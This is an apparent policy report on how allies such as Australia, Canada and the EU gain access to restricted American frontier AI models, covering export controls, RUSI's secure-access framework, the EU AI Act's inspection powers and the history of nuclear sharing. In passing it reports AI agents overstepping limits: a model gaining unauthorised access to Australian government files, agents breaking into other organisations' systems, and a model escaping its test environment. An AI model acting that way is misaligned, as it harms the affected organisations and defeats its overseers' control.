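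Australia got access early, because Mythos Preview never went on general sale, but about two months after the first recipients and without a guarantee. Within two weeks, Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic's most advanced AI* reported that the American government had "pulled the plug". However, the directive named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Australia had received the older Mythos Preview, so ASD may have kept its tool but lost the chance to upgrade. The directive made no exception for Five Eyes agencies, although their staff hold clearances that Anthropic's ordinary foreign customers lack.

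Partners without access to a model can learn about it from partners that have tested it. Britain and Canada renewed an AI security agreement on 13 October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announces more exchange of information on frontier risks and possible coordinated evaluations. A fuller text, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, provides for "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Through these channels, Canada could learn that a new model breaks a certain kind of network defence, but it could not use the model to search its own networks for weaknesses. Britain might need American agencies' consent before passing on information they had supplied.

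### Australia's case for better terms

Two Australian think tanks responded to the June shutdown with different advice on how Australia could get a more secure place. *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* (2026), published in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, argues that Washington has good reason to keep tight control of models that act like weapons and will continue to do so, so Australia needs something to bargain with. The article proposes hosting data centres where American companies would train their models, since Australia has land, renewable energy, stable government and distance from hostile missiles. To attract these companies, Australia would have to compromise on copyright laws that expose them to lawsuits over training data. The article also advises Australia to present itself to Washington as a contributor to American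 dominance, and to build up AI industries with Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada in case this fails.

The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney wants Australia to focus on the terms of access to frontier models. It opposes building an Australian one because it expects each model to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and because France, Japan, India and others have spent heavily without matching the American or Chinese leaders. It says Australia should argue for trusted allies to have priority, or for tiers in which only security agencies and vetted defenders get the strongest models. If officials fear that users can bypass a model's safeguards, the centre wants independent experts, perhaps including Australia's new AI Safety Institute, to examine the evidence first. It also says that hoarding models makes the United States look unreliable as both a supplier and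 an ally.

The bargaining argument is the better answer to a government that already knows its allies are unhappy. But data centres take years to build and give Australia power mainly over the companies that use them. Anthropic could badly want an Australian site and still have to obey an American export order. The tiered scheme is quicker to set up, and OpenAI already runs something like it, but it depends on the American government seeing a benefit in shared defence. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, called the export controls "teething problems", but Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump on AI, thinks an American licensing system for AI models is inevitable and expects it to be informal, without consistent rules. If Ball is right, Australia needs a written commitment more than it needs faster approval of individual requests.

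### The risks of adding recipients

Every new recipient gives attackers another target. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out these risks for RUSI, based on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts. The project, which Google supported, concerned independent evaluators rather than governments. Much of it still applies to governments, because a stolen login works the same way whether it belongs to an evaluator or an official.

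The framework has three levels of access. Black-box access lets the user send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets the user see part of the model's internal workings or train it further on new data. White-box access gives the user the weights, the training data and the developer's documentation. Hurel and colleagues also divide access by what the user interacts with, and rate how much each kind contributes to each risk. The table shows some of their ratings, which they describe as indicative.

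| Risk | Asking questions | Reading the internals | Changing the internals | Reaching the host's computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Harmful use | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
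| Access that outlasts its purpose | Medium | Not applicable | High | High |

"High" means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Even asking the model questions carries a medium risk of theft, because a thief can train an imitation on the answers. The framework also covers accidental leaks and "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one.

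A government that wants to use a model needs less access than a thorough tester does. ASD can look for flaws in Australian networks by asking the model questions and connecting it to its tools, without seeing the weights. A team checking for hidden behaviour may need to examine the model's internals. On these ratings, operational access carries less risk of theft. The ratings only partly capture the risk of harmful use, because Hurel and colleagues had in mind an outsider misusing the model, whereas an intelligence agency might misuse it with its government's approval.

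Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 shows the risk of sending out weights. The company distributed the model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues also describe an August 2025 theft in which attackers took the digital tokens that a trusted chatbot supplier used to reach its customers' systems, then used them to copy large amounts of customer data. An ally with hosted access resembles this supplier, because an attacker who can't break into the host may find the ally's login easier to steal.

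The proposed protections are technical, procedural and contractual. Developers would keep sensitive work inside trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a computer that hide data from the rest of the machine. Users would log in with hardware keys and lose access automatically on a fixed date. Developers and users together would screen staff, review records of each session, report breaches and destroy data afterwards.

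Some of these controls would trouble an intelligence agency. A company, and perhaps the American government, could learn from ASD's session records which Australian systems were vulnerable or whom ASD was investigating. Encryption could hide the requests from the host but would make misuse harder for the host to detect. A cleared team from both countries might review the records, though each country would have to trust the other's reviewers. Automatic expiry is easier to accommodate, because individual logins could lapse every few months while the ally kept its right to new ones.

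### Breach and capture in numbers

Some invented numbers can illustrate how the size of the group matters. Suppose that each of *n* recipients holds the weights and has a 2% chance each year of having them stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a given year is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Suppose also that each recipient has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone trying to seize power unlawfully. If these events are also independent, the chance that all *n* recipients fall under such control is 0.1ⁿ.

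| Recipients | At least one breach | Usurpers control every recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 30 | 45% | Almost zero |

Adding a second recipient provides most of the benefit. It raises the risk of a breach by about 2 percentage points and lowers the risk of total capture by 9. If both events are equally bad, two recipients is best, because a third adds 1.9 points of breach risk and removes only 0.9 points of capture risk. The third becomes worthwhile if total capture is more than about twice as bad as a breach, the fourth if it is about 21 times as bad, and the fifth if it is about 205 times as bad. Someone who thinks a successful coup would be vastly worse than a theft can therefore justify including all five members, but the argument for the last few is much weaker than for the first ally.

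Neither set of events is independent. The five countries use much of the same software, so one flaw could expose several of their systems to attack at once. This makes the chance of at least one breach lower than 9.6%, but a single attack would do more damage. Political capture may also spread if a usurper in one country has allies in another.

Hosted access greatly reduces the risk of a breach. The recipients have no weights to lose, and the host can cancel a stolen login. If only one breach in ten does serious harm before the host notices, the yearly risk per recipient falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one such breach in a given year is about 1% for five recipients and 6% for thirty. The host could still lose the weights itself, but the developer runs that risk anyway. Hosting therefore makes secrecy a much weaker reason to stop at five countries.

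Hosting the model in the home state also lets a usurper there order the company to cut off every ally, leaving nobody outside his control with the model. If the order always works, the chance of this is 10% however many allies have accounts, because he only has to capture one government. In that case, the allies add their share of breach risk but provide no protection against him.

More generally, let *s* be the chance that he cuts off the partners before they can respond. With one partner, he ends up with sole control with probability 0.1 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1], which is 10% when *s* is 1, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 1% when it is 0. At *s* = 0.5, adding three more partners lowers the chance only to 5%, whereas halving *s* with a single partner lowers it to about 3.3%. Making one ally's access hard to switch off therefore lowers the chance of sole control more than giving revocable access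 to three more allies.

One way to combine the advantages is to keep a copy of the weights at a second site in an allied country and let the other members use it remotely. On the invented figures, the second site adds about two points of breach risk, and the usurper needs to control two governments. An Australian data centre might work, but only if Australian staff could keep the model running after the US government ordered the company to stop. That condition would be the hardest part of the arrangement to negotiate, because the United States would be giving up its veto. The site would also need new models as they appeared, or its copy would be out of date within months.

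### Five executives and the countries left out

The Five Eyes alliance has a better claim to legitimacy than a single president's office, because five electorates choose its governments and no one leader can dismiss the others. But the governments have arranged their cooperation on AI through ministers and agency heads, and none of the 2026 statements gives legislators a role in deciding who gets a model or how agencies use it. Involving four more executives alongside the American one does less for public control than involving Congress would.

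The alliance has been slow to disclose its own rules. Britain and the United States agreed to keep the UKUSA agreement secret from third parties, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, according to an account in Newsday. The two governments published early documents from the agreement in 2010, as announced in NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available*, but these covered only the years to 1956. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* describes how the campaign group obtained appendices from 1959 to 1961 by suing. If governments kept the rules for sharing models secret in the same way, voters could wait decades to read them.

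Privacy International also regards the third-party rule as an obstacle to oversight. The rule bars an agency from passing on a partner's information without permission, so the agency can cite it when its own parliament asks questions. If the rule covered a shared model, it could keep a Canadian committee from learning what Canadian officials had done with an American system. A written exception for legislators and inspectors with security clearance in each country would avoid this and make it harder for one agency to hide misuse with another's help.

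The closeness of the five also makes it harder to rely on them as checks on each other. In 1946 Britain and the United States promised not to collect intelligence against each other. An ally that keeps such a promise is badly placed to notice a coup being planned in Washington, and years of trust may make its officials slow to believe the signs. France or Japan might be quicker to suspect something because they have less invested in their relationship with the United States.

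Both are outside the group, as is Germany, and it is hard to justify excluding them on the basis of need, because attackers use the same flaws in French hospitals as in Canadian ones. In June, Anthropic reportedly included all three countries alongside Australia and also extended Mythos Preview to NATO, so it evidently saw no reason to stop at the Five Eyes. The group's boundary dates from the codebreaking of the 1940s and is a poor guide to who can protect a hosted model today.

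If the Five Eyes received models for general use, the gap between them and other countries would also widen, as it could under any allied design. Giving them access only for cyber defence would widen it less, but the countries left out would have to repair their systems later and with weaker tools. Some would probably respond by buying products like Sakana's or Chinese models.

Two members already look beyond the alliance for support on AI. In September, Australia and Canada joined Finland, Norway, Singapore and the European Commission in stating that current efforts to contain AI's risks were not keeping up, as Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* reported. Days later, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald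 Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Australia's 70 years as a Five Eyes partner gave it no say over how an American company ran its agents. Countries outside the alliance face the same danger and could adopt its clearances, matched classifications and limits on passing information on without joining.

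## The European Union: access by invitation and access by law

No member of the European Union belongs to the Five Eyes, so European governments have had to look for other routes to American models. In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, tried two. It asked Anthropic to let it into Project Glasswing, and from 2 August it could also enforce the EU's AI Act, which lets it demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. By the autumn, one EU agency had received a model to test by invitation, and the Commission had used the Act only to send written questions.

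### How Anthropic chose its partners

Most of the roughly 50 organisations that received Mythos Preview in April were American companies. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, and Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* adds Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike. The organisations searched their own code for vulnerabilities and had found more than 10,000 serious ones by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

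On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 further partners in more than 15 countries. It looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, as well as companies and non-profit bodies whose software many governments use. All had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic didn't list in the announcement. Partners could use the model to find flaws, write patches, check software before release, stage practice attacks on their own systems and detect intruders. This is early operational access, but only for cyber defence, and Anthropic could end it at will.

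Choosing partners by the reach of their software is sensible, because a patch for a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, including people in countries with no partners. This approach does less for a government that runs old or custom-built systems, which only its own staff can search. Anthropic also thinks that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A ministry without programmers to do that work would gain little from an invitation.

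The company did not name the countries, but the Financial Times did, citing one person familiar with the matter, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14. Seven are EU members: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland, so every Five Eyes country probably had at least one recipient. 9to5Mac (2026) adds that Samsung was reportedly among the new partners. But a Spanish electricity company can be a partner without the Spanish government having an account. The list is also missing 20 of the EU's 27 members, though it is probably incomplete.

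### Five months of negotiation

The Commission began asking Anthropic for access to Mythos soon after the April launch. By 11 May the two had met four or five times, but the Commission still had no access. OpenAI was already sharing its GPT-5.5-Cyber model with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers with the least risk of leaks and bureaucracy. He said Britain's AISI had a proven record, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

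The American government was probably the larger obstacle. Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos* summarises a CNBC report that Anthropic told the EU it needed American government permission. CNBC's unnamed sources said the administration opposed sharing the model with foreign governments in general because it wanted to keep the American lead in AI. If they are right, officials were guarding against misuse but also protecting a national advantage, which comes close to deliberate entrenchment.

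Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. At about that time, Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA confirmed the offer but said that the two sides were still working out the terms. According to Mediafax, they had yet to settle how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. The Europeans had good reason to argue about this because, like Australia's ASD, they risked revealing their weak systems to the host. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's directive barred all foreigners from the newest version.

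In June the EU lost an offer of access that had not yet taken effect. The Commission said on 1 July that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported. Chatham House wrote that the EU lost access days after getting the offer, and the German Marshall Fund described a negotiated agreement. The Commission's account is the most reliable, because the Commission took part in the talks and had no obvious reason to play down its loss.

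The Commission responded cautiously, warning on 15 June that American controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026), and then took the matter to the White House. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the EU had to regain access to the models through Washington, not Anthropic. *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that American officials probably did not want to cut Europe off, but that export control, which works by nationality, was the only legal tool immediately available. The letter of 26 June doesn't fit this reading well, because it restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations.

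On 10 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). That was three months after the model's release and nine days after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA was not getting. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was only about a week old. The public statements mention only testing, so ENISA has evaluation access but may not be allowed to use either model to search European networks.

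### What Articles 91 and 92 allow

The AI Act gives the Commission rights that do not depend on an invitation. They cover general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that developers must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself.

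The AI Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states before it evaluates a model. It can evaluate one if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. Under the Act, such an investigation would normally follow an alert from the panel of independent scientists, but an alert is not required. The AI Office also does not have to show that the developer broke the law or that the model has harmed anyone.

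*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the European Commission may request, including the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Testers could therefore ask for the helpful-only versions that insiders use. The Commission may also require the developer to stop logging the testers' sessions. Without logs, the developer can't see what the testers are looking for and adjust the model to pass, but it also loses a record that might help it notice a stolen login.

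Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

None of this lets a ministry use a model for its own work. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and an evaluation can only check compliance or investigate systemic risk. An official who used the model to repair the Commission's servers or plan a trade negotiation would be doing neither. Regnier blurred this distinction in May when, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, he said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos once the powers took effect. The Commission could use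 the Act to find out how dangerous Mythos is, but European hospitals and power companies would still need an invitation to defend themselves with it.

### Models outside the European market

Early access matters most while a model is still inside the company, which is where the Act is weakest. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats as an open question whether the Act applies to a model that only its developer uses. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, summarises the case that it does. On this reading, the Act applies once a company releases a system to its own staff or someone uses the system's output in the EU. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but that exemption would end when staff began to use the model for real work.

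Other passages favour the developers. Recital 97, one of the notes that help courts interpret the Act, excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exclusion for a model that only helps its engineers. The Commission could reply that a model which helps to build a product on sale in Europe is essential to that product. The Act also exempts models whose sole purpose is scientific research, but this covers few general-purpose models because most have several purposes.

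| Where the model is | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| On general sale in the EU, like Fable 5 | Yes |
| With selected organisations in the EU, like Mythos 5 | Probably, since supplying a model free of charge can also count as putting it on the market |
| With American organisations only, like Mythos 5.1 | Probably not, unless its output reaches the EU |
| With the developer's staff only | Disputed |
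| Still under test | Generally not, but the Commission claims an exception for models that escape |

This gives developers a bad incentive to withhold restricted models from European partners, because sharing a model with them probably brings it under the Act, while sharing it only at home probably does not. There is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, but strict enforcement could lead developers to invite Europeans less often.

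### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on the requests three days earlier. Some requests asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and asked how they complied with copyright law.

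The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, and Article 91 does oblige a developer to supply what the Commission asks for. The title was odd, though, because elsewhere in the Act a recipient may ignore a "simple" request. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it hadn't written to some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

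In October Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes this as a new investigation on the advice of the scientific panel, which met on 9 October. But the questions covered the same subjects as the August letters on security, so Virkkunen may have been naming two of the companies that received those letters.

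Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because the agents were being tested. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts accept this, the Commission will be able to ask about some unreleased models, but only after something has gone wrong. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that in October the Commission was still only asking for information and had found no infringement.

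The slow start is partly deliberate. The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if the dialogues fail, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office also has few people for the work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the evaluation unit, about a third as many as AISI employs.

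### A published law and a secret threshold

RUSI accepts that governments may have good reasons to inspect models, but objects to the American executive order because the threshold that triggers access is classified. It contrasts this with the AI Act's published powers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the Act, which requires each request for access to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must present its findings, let the developer see the evidence and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The executive order offers developers no comparable way to challenge a decision.

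But a published power can still rest on a poor standard. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces definitions that developers partly set themselves. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose that these are decisions. Testing the model wouldn't reveal them either, since testers who found that it refused 99% of dangerous requests still wouldn't know why the company thought 99% was enough. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would expose them without dictating them. American reviews may well have the same weakness, but nobody outside the process can check.

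The Commission also writes the detailed rules, runs the investigation and imposes the fine, so a developer reaches an independent judge only on appeal. So far, the American government has had far more contact with American models under its secret arrangements than the Commission has had under its public ones. Someone worried about an imminent danger could reasonably prefer secret testing if nobody uses the public right of access. The AI Act is still the more legitimate basis for access, because Washington could publish its criteria, as De Mooy proposed, and keep testing.

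### Reluctance to let in a regulator

According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Unlike AISI, it can respond to a weakness by opening a case that may lead to a fine. Developers therefore have reason to provide only what the law requires, and the AI Office's testers may learn less than AISI does from developers that cooperate voluntarily.

Anthropic's choice of ENISA fits this explanation, since ENISA has no power to fine developers under the AI Act. But the separation is limited, because ENISA also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. OpenAI was willing to share a model with the AI Office directly, so the reluctance varies between companies. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026)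 reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September for industry-led safety standards alongside government oversight. Such standards could keep up with the technology better than legislation, but they would also let the companies set more of the definitions that worry Martino Lena.

The threat of compulsion may have encouraged the company to offer access voluntarily. ENISA got Mythos 5 within six weeks of the Commission's powers taking effect, and a company that expects an inspection has reason to offer a friendlier arrangement first. However, the end of the American export controls in June is at least as good an explanation, and the Commission itself credited "constructive engagement".

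### When American law forbids what EU law demands

Suppose the Commission orders a developer to give it access to a model for evaluation, and the US Commerce Department forbids the company to share the model with foreigners. Article 92 has no exception for a company whose home state won't let it comply. The developer can break American export law, which carries prison sentences, or refuse the Commission and risk the fine. Most companies would obey the American government, as they would if a British testing law created the same conflict. They might also withdraw the model from Europe, which would weaken the Commission's claim to test it. The Commission would find it hard to justify a large fine against a company that was obeying its own government.

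The position is different if Washington only makes a request, as it reportedly did when it wanted AISI to wait. A request is a poor defence against a binding EU decision, so the developer would have to choose between annoying the White House and breaking European law. This gives the EU an advantage over Britain, whose arrangement is voluntary. To block an evaluation under Article 92, the American government would probably have to issue a formal order that the company could show to a court.

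According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Sending these teams to California would not avoid the conflict, because the deemed-export rule would cover European testers there too. The Commission could appoint American experts instead, since its rules on independent experts set no nationality requirement. But export controls might stop those experts from sending their most important findings to Brussels.

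An American licence exception for official evaluations, agreed before a dispute begins, would work better. Axios reported that an EU delegation was in the United States in July to plan a technology dialogue that would include frontier models. Regnier said at the time that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The EU would not have to weaken the AI Act to obtain the exception, but the US administration dislikes European AI rules and would probably ask for something in return.

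### European capacity

Members of the European Parliament pressed Anthropic on Europe's dependence at a hearing on 14 July, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. The Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI the same month. The German Marshall Fund says the plan aims to strengthen Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create regular mechanisms for secure access to them. A separate "technological sovereignty" package supports European open-source AI tools and includes a proposed law to expand the computing infrastructure that frontier models need.

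These plans will not produce a European frontier model soon. Schaefer notes that Mistral, the best-known French developer, has far weaker models and far less money for data centres than the American companies. The German Marshall Fund considers full independence unachievable and expects Europe to move its national security data onto European systems first, while businesses keep using American technology. France's domestic intelligence agency took a step in that direction in June by announcing that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision.

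If a European company reached the frontier, the EU would become the home state. The Commission could then use Article 92 without fear that the US government would forbid the developer to comply, unless the company trained or ran its model in the United States. Article 92 would still give the Commission only a right to test the model. European governments would need a contract with the developer or a new law to use the model for their own work before its release.

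## Earlier sharing with allies: nuclear weapons and satellite navigation

Britain and the European Union both depended on American technology and later built their own. Britain joined the American atomic bomb project in 1943, lost most of its access in 1946 and regained it in 1958. European countries used GPS, the American satellite navigation system, free of charge but still paid for a rival called Galileo.

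The two cases involve different kinds of access. British scientists on the wartime project learned how to build a bomb and took that knowledge home. A government with a model's weights could similarly use them without anyone's permission. GPS users, by contrast, only receive signals from satellites that the United States runs, which is closer to hosted access.

### The terms agreed at Quebec

Britain was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, it showed no enthusiasm in 1941 for President Franklin Roosevelt's proposal of a joint project because it believed its science was ahead. A year later the American effort was much larger, and its leaders were reluctant to let British scientists in. Sir John Anderson, the British minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's early research was "a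 dwindling asset".

Churchill and Roosevelt signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Its main terms, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), were:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give a third party information about it without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what Britain gained commercially from atomic energy after the war.
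- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes over the agreement.

Committee members and their closest advisers would share all information with each other, and scientists working in the same field would have a "full and effective interchange" of ideas. The committee would approve exchanges about the design and operation of large plants case by case. Britain would need this industrial knowledge to make a bomb at home.

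Both governments followed these terms during the war. British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, and Britain gave the consent that the agreement required before the United States used the bomb against Japan, according to a note in the State Department's published records. That requirement gave Britain a veto over American use of the weapon, far more control than any ally has obtained over frontier AI.

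The agreement's preamble justified it only by the needs of the war. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill added that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement" (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). On paper, the United States could no longer end the partnership alone. But Brown writes that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about this promise. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the promise had no effect.

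### A law written in ignorance

In November 1945 President Harry Truman, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Truman and Attlee soon disagreed about what this meant. Attlee thought Britain was entitled to American help with its new plants, since it had given up its own work during the war. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. American officials also feared that a new agreement among the three countries would damage the United Nations talks on international control if it became public, according to Arneson's State Department paper, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The countries kept cooperating on buying uranium, which Attlee complained was the area where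 the United States gained most.

Congress was meanwhile writing a law to put the American programme under civilian control. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which strengthened the legislators who opposed sharing. The bill's section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted atomic data, banned exports of the materials used in bombs, and postponed the sharing of industrial knowledge until effective safeguards against its military use existed. It made no exception for Britain, which had helped to build the first bomb.

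Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), so most of the legislators could not have made an exception for it. Churchill told the House of Commons that he had shown the document to McMahon at the British embassy on 8 January 1952 (Hansard, 1954). In February 1952, The Spectator's *Atomic Competition* (1952) reported that McMahon regretted having framed the act without full knowledge of the wartime agreements.

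His regret suggests that disclosure might have preserved some of the exchange of information. It probably would not have saved Britain's veto, since Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper pressed the administration to end the veto when they learned of it. If Roosevelt had told Congress in 1943, he might have had to offer Britain less, but Congress would have known in 1946 which promises it was breaking.

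### The bargain of 1948

By late 1947 the United States was short of uranium, while Britain held more than 3,000 tons that it couldn't yet use. The two countries had been splitting new ore equally, which gave Britain leverage. The United States had more, because Congress was about to consider the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to rebuild Europe. According to Forrestal in *Memorandum of Conversation*, Vandenberg said he would propose conditions on aid to England if the negotiators failed to get rid of the veto and obtain the ore.

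The British negotiators arrived with orders not to ship any of the stockpile, but after going home to consult, they returned ready to give up most of it. Under the *modus vivendi*, or working arrangement, of 7 January 1948, Britain also gave up its veto, and the United States got all the output of the Belgian Congo's mines for two years. In return, Britain could exchange information in nine agreed areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told Congress's atomic energy committee that the exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" (Lovett, 1948, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*).

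Lovett's officials wrote up the arrangement as the minute of a committee meeting, so it did not need the Senate's approval. A few legislators now knew the terms, but the arrangement was still an executive understanding, and the 1946 act remained in force. Arneson noted several years later that the act had kept the United States from sharing as much under the arrangement as Britain wanted.

Truman gave Attlee another promise in December 1950, when the British feared that he might use the bomb in the Korean War. According to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record*, Truman said he would not consider using it without consulting Britain, but refused to put this in writing, saying that a man's word was no better for being written down. The next day his advisers drafted a weaker statement for the public communiqué. American officials then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes.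 The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

### Britain's bomb and the agreement of 1958

British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb in January 1947. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". The loss of American access was only part of the motive. Bevin also wanted to preserve Britain's standing as a great power, and Britain had begun planning to produce plutonium in September 1945, before Congress passed the act.

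Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 but gained little from it at first. The US Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) had already allowed the American government to share some restricted data with other nations, but three weeks after the test Churchill told the Commons that American law still prevented full technical cooperation (Hansard, 1952). In November the United States exploded a far more powerful thermonuclear device, leaving Britain behind again. The British cabinet decided in 1954 to develop a hydrogen bomb.

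Relations between Britain and the United States collapsed in 1956, when the United States opposed the British and French attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. They recovered quickly after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans began to fear that they had fallen behind in missiles. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan travelled to Washington that month, and President Dwight Eisenhower promised to encourage close cooperation between British and American scientists. Britain held its first successful hydrogen bomb test in November.

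Congress then changed the law. *Public Law 85-479* (2 July 1958) let the president transfer parts and materials for nuclear weapons to an ally, provided that the ally "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Britain's own capability was therefore a legal condition for the transfers. Congress had good reason to impose this condition, because giving weapon designs to a country that already had the bomb did not create a new nuclear power. Britain also had research and materials to offer in exchange.

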